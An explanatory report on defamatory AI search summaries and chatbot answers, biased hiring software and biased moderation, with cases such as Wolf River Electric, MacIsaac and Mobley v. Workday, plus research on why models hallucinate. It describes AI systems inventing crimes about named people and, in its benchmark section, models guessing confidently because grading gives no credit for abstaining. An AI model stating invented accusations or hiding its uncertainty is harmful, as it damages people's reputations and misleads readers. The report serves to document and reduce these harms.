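# False accusations, biased hiring and biased moderation by AI systems in use: how to find, measure and reduce them

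## Three kinds of harm and the terms needed to judge them

This report covers three kinds of harm that companies' AI systems can cause. A chatbot or search engine may publish a false accusation, hiring software may give one group of applicants worse chances than another, and moderation software may take down one group's permitted posts more often than everyone else's. To prove or stop such a harm, one has to know what kind of system produced it and how good the evidence is.

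In December 2025, a First Nation north of Halifax cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after seeing a Google summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender, according to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025).

In the United States, Derek Mobley says he has applied for over 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use screening software from Workday, and that every application failed. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarised his claims of discrimination by race, age and disability in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025).

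In moderation, a user might greet a friend in African American English with a word that an outsider could take for an insult. The platform's software might then give the post a high abuse score and remove it, although the post breaks no rule.

### What each kind of system produces

Chatbots and AI search summaries use a large language model (LLM), a model that learns from large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. Google's search summary, the AI Overview, appears above the ordinary search results. The regional court in Munich described how an AI Overview is produced in a judgment against Google (LG München I, 2026). The user enters search terms, algorithms sort pages by their likely relevance, and a generative model condenses representative results into a short text. Link symbols beside each passage open search results that may be relevant to the passage but are not guaranteed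 to support it. *Retrieval* means fetching documents for a model to draw on.

Someone can check such a text for errors, for example by finding out whether MacIsaac has convictions for sexual offences. A *false attribution* is output that assigns to a real, named person an act, statement or record that is not theirs.

A screening tool gives the recruiter a score, a grade or a ranked list. Workday's Candidate Skills Match, one of the features in Mobley's case, extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and reports "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". Nobody can look up whether "fair" was the correct grade for a given applicant. People usually discover bias in such a tool only by comparing many applicants or by submitting two applications that differ in a single respect.

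A moderation classifier gives each post a score from 0 to 1, and the platform acts when the score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a post that scores 0.75 stays up. If the platform lowers the threshold to 0.7 to catch more abuse, the same post comes down, along with other posts that break no rule. If a classifier tends to give higher scores to harmless posts in one dialect, the platform will remove more harmless posts by speakers of that dialect, even though it applies the same threshold to everyone.

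LLMs now do all three jobs. An employer can give one a job description and a résumé and ask for a score out of ten, and a platform can give one its rules and a post and ask whether the post breaks them. Some of the hiring and moderation tools in dispute are older models, such as classifiers trained on labelled examples to do one task, which cannot generate text. Mobley's age claim covers applications from September 2020 onwards, two years before ChatGPT made chatbots common, so a test of a 2026 chatbot is weak evidence about how the earliest of those applicants were treated.

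One supplier's product can also contain several models. Workday told the court in November 2026 that two companies built the three features the plaintiffs challenge, and that the features learned from different data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

### From training data to the person affected

Errors can enter at every stage of building and using an AI system. A developer collects data and trains a model on it, a customer configures the product, and a human reviewer may or may not check the output before it leads to a decision about someone.

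| Stage | Chatbot or search summary | Screening tool | Moderation classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web text with mistakes, old news and people who share a name | Past hiring decisions, or the profiles of current staff | Posts that human labellers marked as abusive or acceptable |
| Training | Favours likely wording, which may be false | Favours agreement with past choices, good or bad | Favours agreement with the labellers |
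| Configuration | The operator chooses which queries get an answer and which pages feed it | The employer writes the requirements and switches features on or off | The platform writes the rules and sets the threshold |
| Human review | Usually none before the reader sees the text | A recruiter, who may follow the grade or ignore it | A moderator, often only after an appeal |
| Person affected | Loses reputation or work when others believe the text | Loses an interview, usually without learning why | Loses a post or an account |

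Mobley and his fellow plaintiffs have alleged several of these entry points in court but have not yet proved them. They say the algorithms behind one product, the Workday Assessment Connector, learned only from a company's current employees, which would favour applicants who resemble those employees. They also say the product detects which protected groups an employer disfavours and then recommends members of those groups less often. Workday answered that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI features. Judge Lin noted that Workday had offered no evidence for this.

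Another allegation concerns *proxies*, features that reveal group membership without stating it. In June 2026 the judge allowed one plaintiff to argue that hiring algorithms can detect medical leave, or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, and screen people out because they seem to have been ill. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes the ruling.

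Search summaries can also go wrong at retrieval. MacIsaac later learned that the accusations came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. In the Munich case, Google's overview confused two publishing houses with unrelated companies and linked the publishers to subscription scams. The court found that the search results themselves made no such claims, as Jacqueline So reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026). In cases like these, the underlying articles may be accurate, but the system joins a story to the wrong name, which cleaner training data would not necessarily prevent.

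Whether a model assesses a given person depends on how the software is configured. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and the company says that its recruiting customers may "enable, disable, use, or ignore" the features. It now argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 or more people who have joined the age claim. If that is right, many of the rejections may have come from recruiters who never saw an AI grade.

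Human reviewers can catch errors, but a supplier can also hold them responsible for the outcome. Workday says that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject. Judge Lin held in 2025 that Mobley's legal theory does not depend on automatic rejection, because it concerns software that takes part in the decision. A grade can take part in the decision without settling it, since a recruiter with 400 applications and one afternoon may open only those marked "strong".

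Google generates its overviews automatically and the user is normally the first person to read one, so correction has to start with a complaint. The Munich publishers' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

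### Measures of unequal treatment

The *selection rate* is the share of a group's applicants who pass a hiring step. If 100 of 200 applicants under forty pass a screen, and 30 of 100 applicants aged forty or over do, the rates are 50% and 30%. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, here 30 / 50 = 0.6. The ratio does not show whether any single rejection was right. It would be 0.6 whether the older applicants had fewer of the required skills or the tool marked them down for long careers.

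Calculating a *false positive rate* requires a judgment about each case. In moderation, it is the share of permitted posts that a system wrongly flags or removes, so somebody must first decide which posts the rules permit. Suppose a platform removes 50 of 1,000 permitted posts in one dialect and 200 of 10,000 in another. Speakers of the first dialect have fewer posts wrongly removed but face a higher rate, 5% against 2%. A platform cannot calculate this rate from its count of removed posts alone, because most of the permitted posts in the denominator were never removed.

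US employment law distinguishes two kinds of hiring discrimination. *Intentional discrimination*, also called disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of their group, as when an employer sets its software to reject everyone over 55. *Disparate impact* means unequal results from a rule that appears neutral, regardless of intent. For example, a preference for recent graduates excludes most older applicants even though it does not mention age.

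Disparate impact is a suitable theory for complaints about software because plaintiffs can seldom show that anyone wanted a model to discriminate. Mobley is suing on this theory. Under the test that Judge Lin applied to the age claim, a plaintiff must show a significant disparity, identify the specific practice, and show that the practice caused the disparity. An impact ratio of 0.6 is evidence only of a disparity. A plaintiff who proves all three elements can still lose if the employer shows that the practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age.

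Federal agencies have largely left disparate impact claims to private plaintiffs. In April 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Mobley's suit has continued despite the directive.

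### Four grades of evidence

Public discussion of these harms often runs together an allegation, a controlled test, a regulator's finding and a court's finding.

An *allegation* is what one side asserts, whether in a complaint, an interview or a legal brief. It can survive several rulings without being proven. A defendant who moves to dismiss a case argues that the plaintiff has no claim "even if everything in the complaint is true", as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true only to decide the motion, and a refusal to dismiss means that those facts would be unlawful if the plaintiff proved them. After the June 2026 ruling, CXM's *What the Workday Ruling Means for AI Hiring Discrimination* (2026) accurately reported that Workday must now defend the claims, which is as far as the ruling went.

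The 2025 order also required little proof. Judge Lin asked for "substantial allegations" that the applicants were in a similar position and declined Workday's request to demand more proof at that stage. The order's immediate effect was to let Mobley notify others and invite them to join. Workday's replies are also one side's assertions. On 9 March 2027, the judge will hear Workday's latest motion, which asks her to break up the group.

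In a *controlled test*, a researcher changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed. A matched-résumé test gives a hiring model résumés that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the name, and compares the scores. A moderation test can use pairs of posts that mean the same thing in two dialects. With enough pairs to rule out chance, a controlled test is the best available evidence that the changed feature caused the difference in results. It is poor evidence that anyone was denied a job, because the researcher chose the model, the instructions and the vacancy, while a real employer may have used an older version, configured it differently or ignored its scores.

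A *regulator's finding* is a conclusion that a public body reaches after investigating a case and applying a legal standard to it. The EEOC, for instance, can find reasonable cause to believe an employer discriminated. Such a finding carries weight but does not bind a court. Regulators also take part in disputes without making findings. The EEOC backed Mobley against an earlier motion to dismiss, when the argument was about what the law covers and the facts were still untested.

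A *court's finding* rests on evidence that both sides could contest, and its scope is often narrow. On 28 May 2026 LG München I prohibited Google from repeating particular statements about the two publishers. It banned eight of the ten statements that one publisher had asked it to ban, and seven of the other's nine. The judgment does not establish how often AI Overviews are wrong, and Google has called the errors "specific and narrow". The judgment is also provisional. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes it as an interim injunction. The publishers relied on affidavits to show that they had no connection with the dubious companies, and Google said in June that it would appeal.

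Many disputes end before a court reaches a finding. MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026 and discontinued the suit on 29 July, as Powless reported in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026). The best public evidence in his case comes from the First Nation that cancelled the concert. It apologised online and acknowledged that it had acted on incorrect information.

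## How to record and classify a false statement about a named person

A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and a search engine can change its summary overnight, so a saved copy may be the only proof that a false statement existed. Anyone who finds one should save it before complaining to the company, because a successful complaint also removes the evidence.

### What to record

| Item | What to save | What it can later prove |
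|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Every word typed, earlier messages in the conversation, any suggested search the user clicked | Whether the user asked for an accusation or got one unasked |
| Product and version | The product, the model name if visible, whether web search was on, whether the user was signed in | Which company answers for the text, and which system an expert should test |
| Date and time | The moment of each capture, with the time zone | Whether the output came before or after a complaint, and which articles existed by then |
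| Full output | The whole text with its links and warnings, before and after expanding it | The exact words, and what an ordinary reader would have seen |
| Cited sources | A copy of every linked page, made the same day | Whether the sources support the statement |
| Repeated runs | Every result from new sessions with the same prompt, correct answers included | Whether the error was a rare accident or a regular result |
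| Other readers | Their own screenshots, the words they typed, what they did next | That someone else read the statement and acted on it |
| Notice to the company | The complaint, its date, the reference number and the reply | When the company learned of the error |

The exact words matter because courts rule on particular sentences. The Munich court banned some statements about the two publishers and declined to ban others, so a claimant who can only paraphrase an output gives a judge little to rule on. Screenshots are easy to fake. It is harder to dispute a screen recording, a shared link to the conversation on the company's own site, or the same result from a second person who repeats the search on another device.

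The record should also include any warnings the system displayed. When the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over an embezzlement claim that ChatGPT had invented, OpenAI won partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could not open the document, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. In its complaint against Google, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), the Minnesota solar installer Wolf River Electric alleges that the notice "Generative AI is experimental" appeared only after a user clicked "Show more". Capturing the page before and after that click would show whether the notice was visible without it.

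Repeated runs are necessary because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a false answer in one run and a correct one in the next. Suppose an accusation appears in one run out of ten on average. Someone who tries the prompt five times has a 59% chance of never seeing it (0.9⁵). After 20 runs, the chance is still 12%. If a company tries a prompt three or four times and cannot reproduce the error, that is weak evidence that the error does not occur.

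Each run should use a new session with any memory feature switched off. Earlier text in a conversation affects the next answer, so one false accusation makes another more likely. A search engine may show the same stored summary to twenty people, in which case the twenty results count as a single run.

People who look up their own names can prove what the system produced, but defamation law requires that the statement reached somebody else. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers write that a single other reader may be enough if a court treats the company as the speaker. The most useful evidence comes from that reader, such as an email explaining a cancelled order, with the screenshot attached.

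The record should separate outputs from before and after the claimant complained to the company, because courts usually judge fault at the time of publication. A warning sent in June is weak evidence about an output from May but much better evidence about one from July. The claimant should therefore rerun the same prompts after complaining and keep the results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), James Keene, a former FBI operative, did something like this and alleges that false statements continued into late September 2026, long after he had complained.

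### Four types of error

A quick way to classify a false accusation is to search for the story without the person's name. If no such crime or lawsuit exists, the model probably invented the story. If the crime or lawsuit is real, the investigator should find out who the actual culprit or defendant was, and whether the named person appears in the same documents in another role.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It described a man who had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received 21 years in prison. It also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The privacy group noyb, which took his case to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, searched newspaper archives for another man with that history and could not explain where the story came from. As far as anyone can tell from outside, the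 story is outright invention. There is no article to correct or namesake to distinguish him from, so only the company that runs the model can fix the error. The true details make the story more dangerous because a neighbour who recognised them would have reason to believe the rest.

*Battle v. Microsoft*, filed in 2023, concerns a summary by Microsoft's search engine Bing that combined true facts about two different men. Jeffery Battle teaches and writes about aerospace. Jeffrey Battle, whose first name is spelled slightly differently, went to prison for seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States. The summary introduced the educator as "The Aerospace Professor" and then, after the word "However", gave the other man's prison sentence. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers identify "However" as the word that merged the two biographies. The remedy for a merged identity is to separate the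 two people's records, and the claimant can help by sending the company details that do not match, such as a birth date or home state. No court has decided whether Microsoft was liable, because the judge sent the dispute to arbitration in October 2024.

Martin Bernklau is a German journalist who covered court cases around Tübingen for many years. In August 2024 he entered his name and town into Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, which described him as a child abuser, an escaped psychiatric patient and a fraudster who preyed on widows. Those descriptions came from the crimes and histories of defendants in trials he had reported on. The system had identified him and found his articles correctly but mistook his role in them. Court reporters are likely to be affected by this error because their bylines appear beside descriptions of crimes. Lawyers, judges, witnesses and victims are also likely to be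 affected. To prevent the error, a system has to work out who did what in each document, which is harder than checking that a name and an accusation occur on the same page.

The fourth type overstates a real record. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud and of selling unregistered crypto tokens. A federal court found that he had broken the registration rules but made no finding on fraud, because the disputed facts would have needed a trial. He then settled without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations and agreed to pay $100,000. Grybniak has since sued Google and X over AI outputs about the case, according to *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

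X's chatbot Grok wrote that, according to the SEC and a federal court ruling, Grybniak had committed securities fraud. In the blog's assessment, the reference to the SEC seems true and the reference to the court does not. Another output, which described him as "legally held responsible for making material misrepresentations", is harder to judge because the settlement included court orders under two antifraud provisions that do not require intent. Anyone classifying such a statement has to split it into separate claims and check each against the court record, since a press release or news story may not clearly distinguish between an allegation, a settlement and a finding. Correcting the output is also delicate, because a filter that blocked every mention of Grybniak and fraud together would hide the fact that the SEC accused him of it.

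### Wolf River Electric and its four sources

According to Wolf River Electric's complaint, its employees discovered around 2 September 2024 that Google was publishing a false claim about the company. According to the first AI Overview quoted in the complaint, the firm "is currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General". The alleged misconduct included misleading customers about savings, high-pressure selling, and tricking homeowners into contracts with hidden fees. Wolf River says the attorney general has never sued it.

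Google attached four sources: a newspaper article, The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota homeowners say they were hit with huge hidden fees* (2024); a customer review on the website Angie's List; a press release, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison sues solar-panel sales companies, lenders for defrauding Minnesota homeowners* (2022); and a short report on the same lawsuit from the radio station KROC-AM News.

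| Cited source | Whom the attorney general was suing | Wolf River's part in it | Mentions a lawsuit against Wolf River? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Minnesota Star Tribune | Four lenders: GoodLeap, Sunlight Financial, Dividend Finance and Mosaic | One customer criticises its sales offer | No |
| Angie's List review | Nobody, by the complaint's account | Apparently the company under review | No, by the complaint's account |
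| Minnesota Attorney General's Office | Four Utah sales companies, three of their executives and three lenders | None | No |
| KROC-AM News | The same companies, executives and lenders | None | No |

None of the four therefore supports the central claim. Some of the surrounding text can be traced to accusations against the Utah companies, which helps to explain the error. The attorney general's office had accused those companies of promising customers that they would never get another electricity bill, training salespeople in high-pressure tactics, and leaving panels unconnected to the grid. Google's summary presents all of these as accusations against Wolf River.

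The Star Tribune article contains a possible link between Wolf River and the lawsuit. Steve Gage, a homeowner in Rochester, told the newspaper that Wolf River had offered him a $72,500 system financed through Dividend, one of the lenders in the lawsuit, with a free cruise as an incentive. Two other companies quoted roughly $40,000. Gage called the experience "incredibly predatory" and signed an affidavit for the attorney general. Wolf River declined to comment on his case. The article about the attorney general's lawsuit therefore mentions Wolf River as the seller in one witness's account, but Google's summary called the company a defendant.

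That makes the case most similar to Bernklau's. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers list it among cases of false implication, but the overview stated the lawsuit as fact. Outsiders can only infer how the system combined the texts, because only Google could show which passages the model received.

The trade news site PPC Land incorrectly wrote that none of the cited sources mentioned Wolf River. Google could easily rebut a claimant who repeated this. Another overview that Wolf River quotes refers to a free cruise and to homeowners who called the sales tactics "predatory". Both details match Gage's account, although the overview refers to one man as "some homeowners". A careful claimant would dispute the sentence about the lawsuit but not the mention of the cruise.

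Different searches produced different claims. In one overview, the attorney general sued Wolf River in 2022, and in another, in March 2024. A third referred to court judgments that had returned over $300,000 to consumers. The two dates come from real lawsuits, the first against the Utah sellers and the second against the lenders. If the year of a lawsuit changes with the wording of the search, a reader has good reason to doubt that the lawsuit exists, but customers who searched only once could not see the change.

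The complaint also has a gap in its dates. The Star Tribune published its article on 8 November 2024, two months after Wolf River's employees say they discovered the problem. The overview that cites it must be later than the discovery, and the complaint does not give the date it was captured. Wolf River may well have seen an earlier version in September, but without a dated copy it will need other evidence to prove that.

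### Losses and the state of the case

Wolf River's complaint gives dollar values for four deals it lost between 3 and 11 March 2025, which total roughly $390,000. One customer ended a $39,680 contract and mentioned lawsuits that came up on Google. Another turned down a $26,400 proposal after reading online that the attorney general was suing the company. A third cancelled a $150,000 system even though the chief executive had explained that the claim was false. A non-profit withdrew from solar and lighting projects worth about $174,000, citing "several lawsuits in the last year".

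The evidence that Google's summary caused these losses varies in strength. The first and third customers named Google as the source. In the words the complaint quotes, the non-profit, which accounted for the largest loss, mentioned the attorney general's office but not where it had read about the lawsuits. The strongest evidence that a customer read the false text is a screenshot of it that another customer sent to a salesperson on 5 March. The complaint includes that customer among those who left because of Google's statements, but it gives no contract or price.

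Wolf River claims far more in total. A letter served with the complaint put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and in June 2025 the company estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. None of the four listed deals fell through in 2024. To support the bigger figures, Wolf River will have to show that the overview caused many more lost sales and rule out other causes, such as price, competitors or the Star Tribune article. Even so, The Volokh Conspiracy describes the case as considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because the company has evidence of real losses and does not appear to be a public figure.

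Wolf River tried Google's own correction tools without success before suing, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). Google later said it had "acted quickly to fix" the problem. PPC Land reported that on 11 November 2025, eight months after Wolf River sued, a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced a statement that the attorney general was suing the company. That single dated search is a useful record because it shows that Google had not fixed every version of the error, though not how many people were still seeing it.

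Four of Wolf River's officers have joined the company as plaintiffs because some overviews named them, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*. Google moved the case from state to federal court in June 2025, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back on 9 January 2026 because Google had missed the deadline, as reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). Google had 30 days to move the case once it knew how much money was at stake, which it learned from the $24.7 million letter it received on 14 March 2025. The ruling did not address whether Google is liable. In February 2026 Quinn Emanuel's lawyers described the case as still in its pre-trial phase.

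### How the MacIsaac case ended

Ashley MacIsaac's case is a merged identity like Battle's, but he had even less in common with the man in the underlying articles, sharing only a last name and a region. The AI Overview said MacIsaac had been convicted of sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, according to The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026). The overview also said he was on the national sex offender registry.

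The host, the Sipekne'katik First Nation, confirmed in its apology that the concert was cancelled. An admission like this is very strong evidence because it comes from an identifiable reader with no stake in the lawsuit and connects the false summary to a specific loss. It was also against the host's interest to admit its own mistake.

MacIsaac discontinued his suit in July 2026, about five months after he filed it in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice. A discontinuance is a plaintiff's decision to stop, so it doesn't settle whether Google was at fault, and it isn't evidence that the accusation was true. The case clearly documents one harm, but it gives no guidance on who should pay for it because the court never tested Google's defence.

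### Did the user provoke it?

Companies can object that users cause these outputs with leading prompts. The question "What was Jane Doe convicted of?" presupposes a conviction, and a model that produces likely continuations may supply the details. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers say that the company's lack of control over what users type also complicates the question of fault.

An investigator can test this objection by writing several questions about the same person, starting with "Who is Jane Doe?", then "Has Jane Doe had any legal trouble?", and ending with the question about her conviction. The investigator asks each question, say, 30 times, using a new session each time, then repeats the series with a few invented names, or with real people who have similar jobs and no criminal record.

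Suppose the neutral question never produces an accusation, but the leading question produces one in 18 of 30 runs for Jane Doe and in 17 of 30 for an invented name. The wording of the question then explains nearly all of the accusations, and the company's objection is a good one. If the leading question instead produces an accusation 18 times for Jane Doe and never for anyone else, the system has connected her name with crime, and the question only brings this out. If even six of the 30 neutral runs contain the accusation, the user is not to blame for those six.

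Several of the known cases pass the simplest version of this test. Holmen asked who he was, and Bernklau typed a name and a town. Keene alleges that a question about his net worth got the reply that his name "refers to a criminal". Grybniak's case is less clear because Grok's answer begins with "Yes", which suggests that somebody had asked whether he committed fraud.

Wolf River's evidence is weakest here because every search it quotes contains the word "lawsuit" or "sued". The company replies that Google's autocomplete suggested those words to people who typed its name, and the complaint partly supports this. It reproduces the full web addresses of six result pages. One part of each address holds the final query, and another is generally understood to hold what the user had typed before choosing a suggestion. For the first overview, the user had typed only "wolf river", and the final query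 was "wolf river electric lawsuit". For a later one, the user had typed "wolf river electric sued by attorney", and the final query added only the word "general".

Google explains that autocomplete reflects real searches by other people. This suggests that members of the public were looking for a Wolf River lawsuit, although some may have started only after reading about one in an AI Overview. It also limits the force of the objection that the query was leading. A homeowner about to spend $40,000 on solar panels has an ordinary reason to search for a contractor's name with "lawsuit" or "complaint", and the correct answer was that the attorney general had not sued Wolf River. A leading query may reduce the number of people who saw the false statement, but those who did see it were likely to be customers still deciding. The complaint lacks a series of dated searches for the company's name alone,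 which Wolf River could have done in an afternoon.

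## Why models make false statements about people, and how to measure how often

A language model can make false statements about a person even if all its training data was true. This happens partly because of how developers train and test models. Systems that search the web before answering avoid some of these errors but introduce others.

### Facts that appear only once

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which produces a *base model*. In *post-training*, developers adjust the base model to answer questions helpfully and avoid falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why errors arise in pretraining and why post-training fails to remove them.

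In the paper's main example, the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

A model can learn the rules of spelling from examples, but it cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's. A base model's error rate on birthdays therefore depends on how often it completes a statement about a birthday that was missing from its training text.

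Alan Turing found that the share of items occurring exactly once in a random sample is roughly the probability that the next item will be new. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements concern people who appear only once, about 20% of further statements will concern people who have not appeared at all. A base model that imitates the text faithfully will also produce birthdays for such people about 20% of the time, and for each of them 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The number of people mentioned once serves only to estimate how many others are missing. The model may have memorised the birthdays of the people mentioned once, so the errors need not concern them.

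The full result is a lower bound:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers, *N* is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text. The bound holds with probability at least 99%. For birthdays, with *s* = 0.2, *E* = 364, *N* = 100 million and δ = 0, the bound is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0145, or 18%. With only one million examples it falls to about 8%, so the 20% rule is an approximation for very large datasets.

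The proof assumes that the training text contains no false statements and that users' questions have the same distribution as the questions in that text. If either assumption is false, the error rate is likely to be higher. The proof also assumes that each question has one correct answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers about anyone else. Birthdays nearly fit this assumption, but nationality does not, because a person's surname is a clue to their nationality.

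The remaining condition is that δ is small. Pretraining tends to ensure this, because a model whose probabilities were consistently too high or too low would predict text better if it rescaled them. OpenAI found that the base model of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published an earlier version of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). It assumed that all plausible statements missing from the training data were equally likely to be true, to within a fixed factor. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of their bound guarantees nothing once the training data grows past a limit set by the number of plausible statements it leaves out. Kalai and Vempala needed a further assumption to remove that limit.

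Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 film facts at a time and varied the share of facts that appeared once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. False statements rose more slowly than the share of facts that appeared once because calibration also worsened, and the bound subtracts miscalibration. In tests that included fine-tuned language models and biographical text, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut false statements by up to 40%. The repetition made the models overconfident about facts they had learned well, so they produced fewer doubtful statements.

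Even so, false statements are avoidable in a finished product. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never invents anything. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web summary of the research, explains that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can decline to answer those questions.

### Why private people are the hard case

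Models rarely get the capital of a country wrong because their training text repeats it so often. Thousands of pages also give Einstein's birthday, but a private person's may appear only once, in an obituary, or not at all.

In *SpanUQ* (2026), the model Qwen3-14B hallucinated more often about less prominent people. It wrote biographies of 2,000 people chosen by their Wikipedia traffic, and its hallucination rate was about three times as high for those with fewer than 10,000 page views a month as for those with more than 100,000. Even the less prominent people in the study were on Wikipedia, which most people are not.

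Most people have no criminal convictions, so a model that always denied them would nearly always be right, which isn't possible with a fact like a birthday. The single-occurrence argument gives a reason to expect a base model to invent facts about private people, but not to expect those facts to be crimes. What the model invents probably depends on the kinds of text in which private people's names usually appear. Local newspapers name many people only because of a crime, an accident or a lawsuit, so a question about an unknown person may lead a model to write something like a court report. That could explain a story like the one about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

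Being well known only partly protects people from false statements by models. Academics list their publications on web pages, in CVs and in reference lists, yet models often invent references. In a test of three chatbots, none gave the right title or year for Kalai's dissertation. Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to a poor model rather than missing data. In the later version of their work, they suggest this cause for invented references, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Models can also repeat falsehoods in their training text.

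### How grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests of AI models discourage it. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or no answer, so even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than "I don't know". Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to choose versions that guess.

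Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a response that does not help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair response with factual errors, so an invented answer may still score higher than an honest refusal.

The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three rows below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

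| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Wrong | 20.8 | 76.8 |
| No answer | 63.2 | 2.6 |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Score if an error costs 9 points | −171.2 | −670.6 |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to always guess, with no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy had been lower before because it guessed less often.

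The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors and state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points, a correct one should earn one point, and "I don't know" should score zero. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right then expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for t = 0.75, which is a slip.)

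At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure someone has a conviction would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point for saying so, and should decline to answer. At 95%, it would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points and should answer, but one in twenty such answers would still be a false accusation. The penalty is also the same for a wrong middle name and an invented murder. A test of accusations could set t at 0.999, which deducts 999 points for an error.

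If a test states the penalty for errors, its designers don't have to agree on the correct confidence threshold, because a good model should be able to follow any threshold it receives. The drawback, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that real users rarely state a penalty. Good results on such a test may therefore not carry over to ordinary use, such as when someone asks a chatbot about a neighbour.

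Developers can also reward models during training for declining to answer. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The experiments included competition mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Checking facts about private people this way is much harder.

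### Signals for known and unknown names

A model needs some internal sign that it lacks an answer in order to decline when it should. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signs in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate signals.

Researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, then looked for signals active for only one class. One signal in the smaller Gemma model responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two signals separated known from unknown films, songs and cities.

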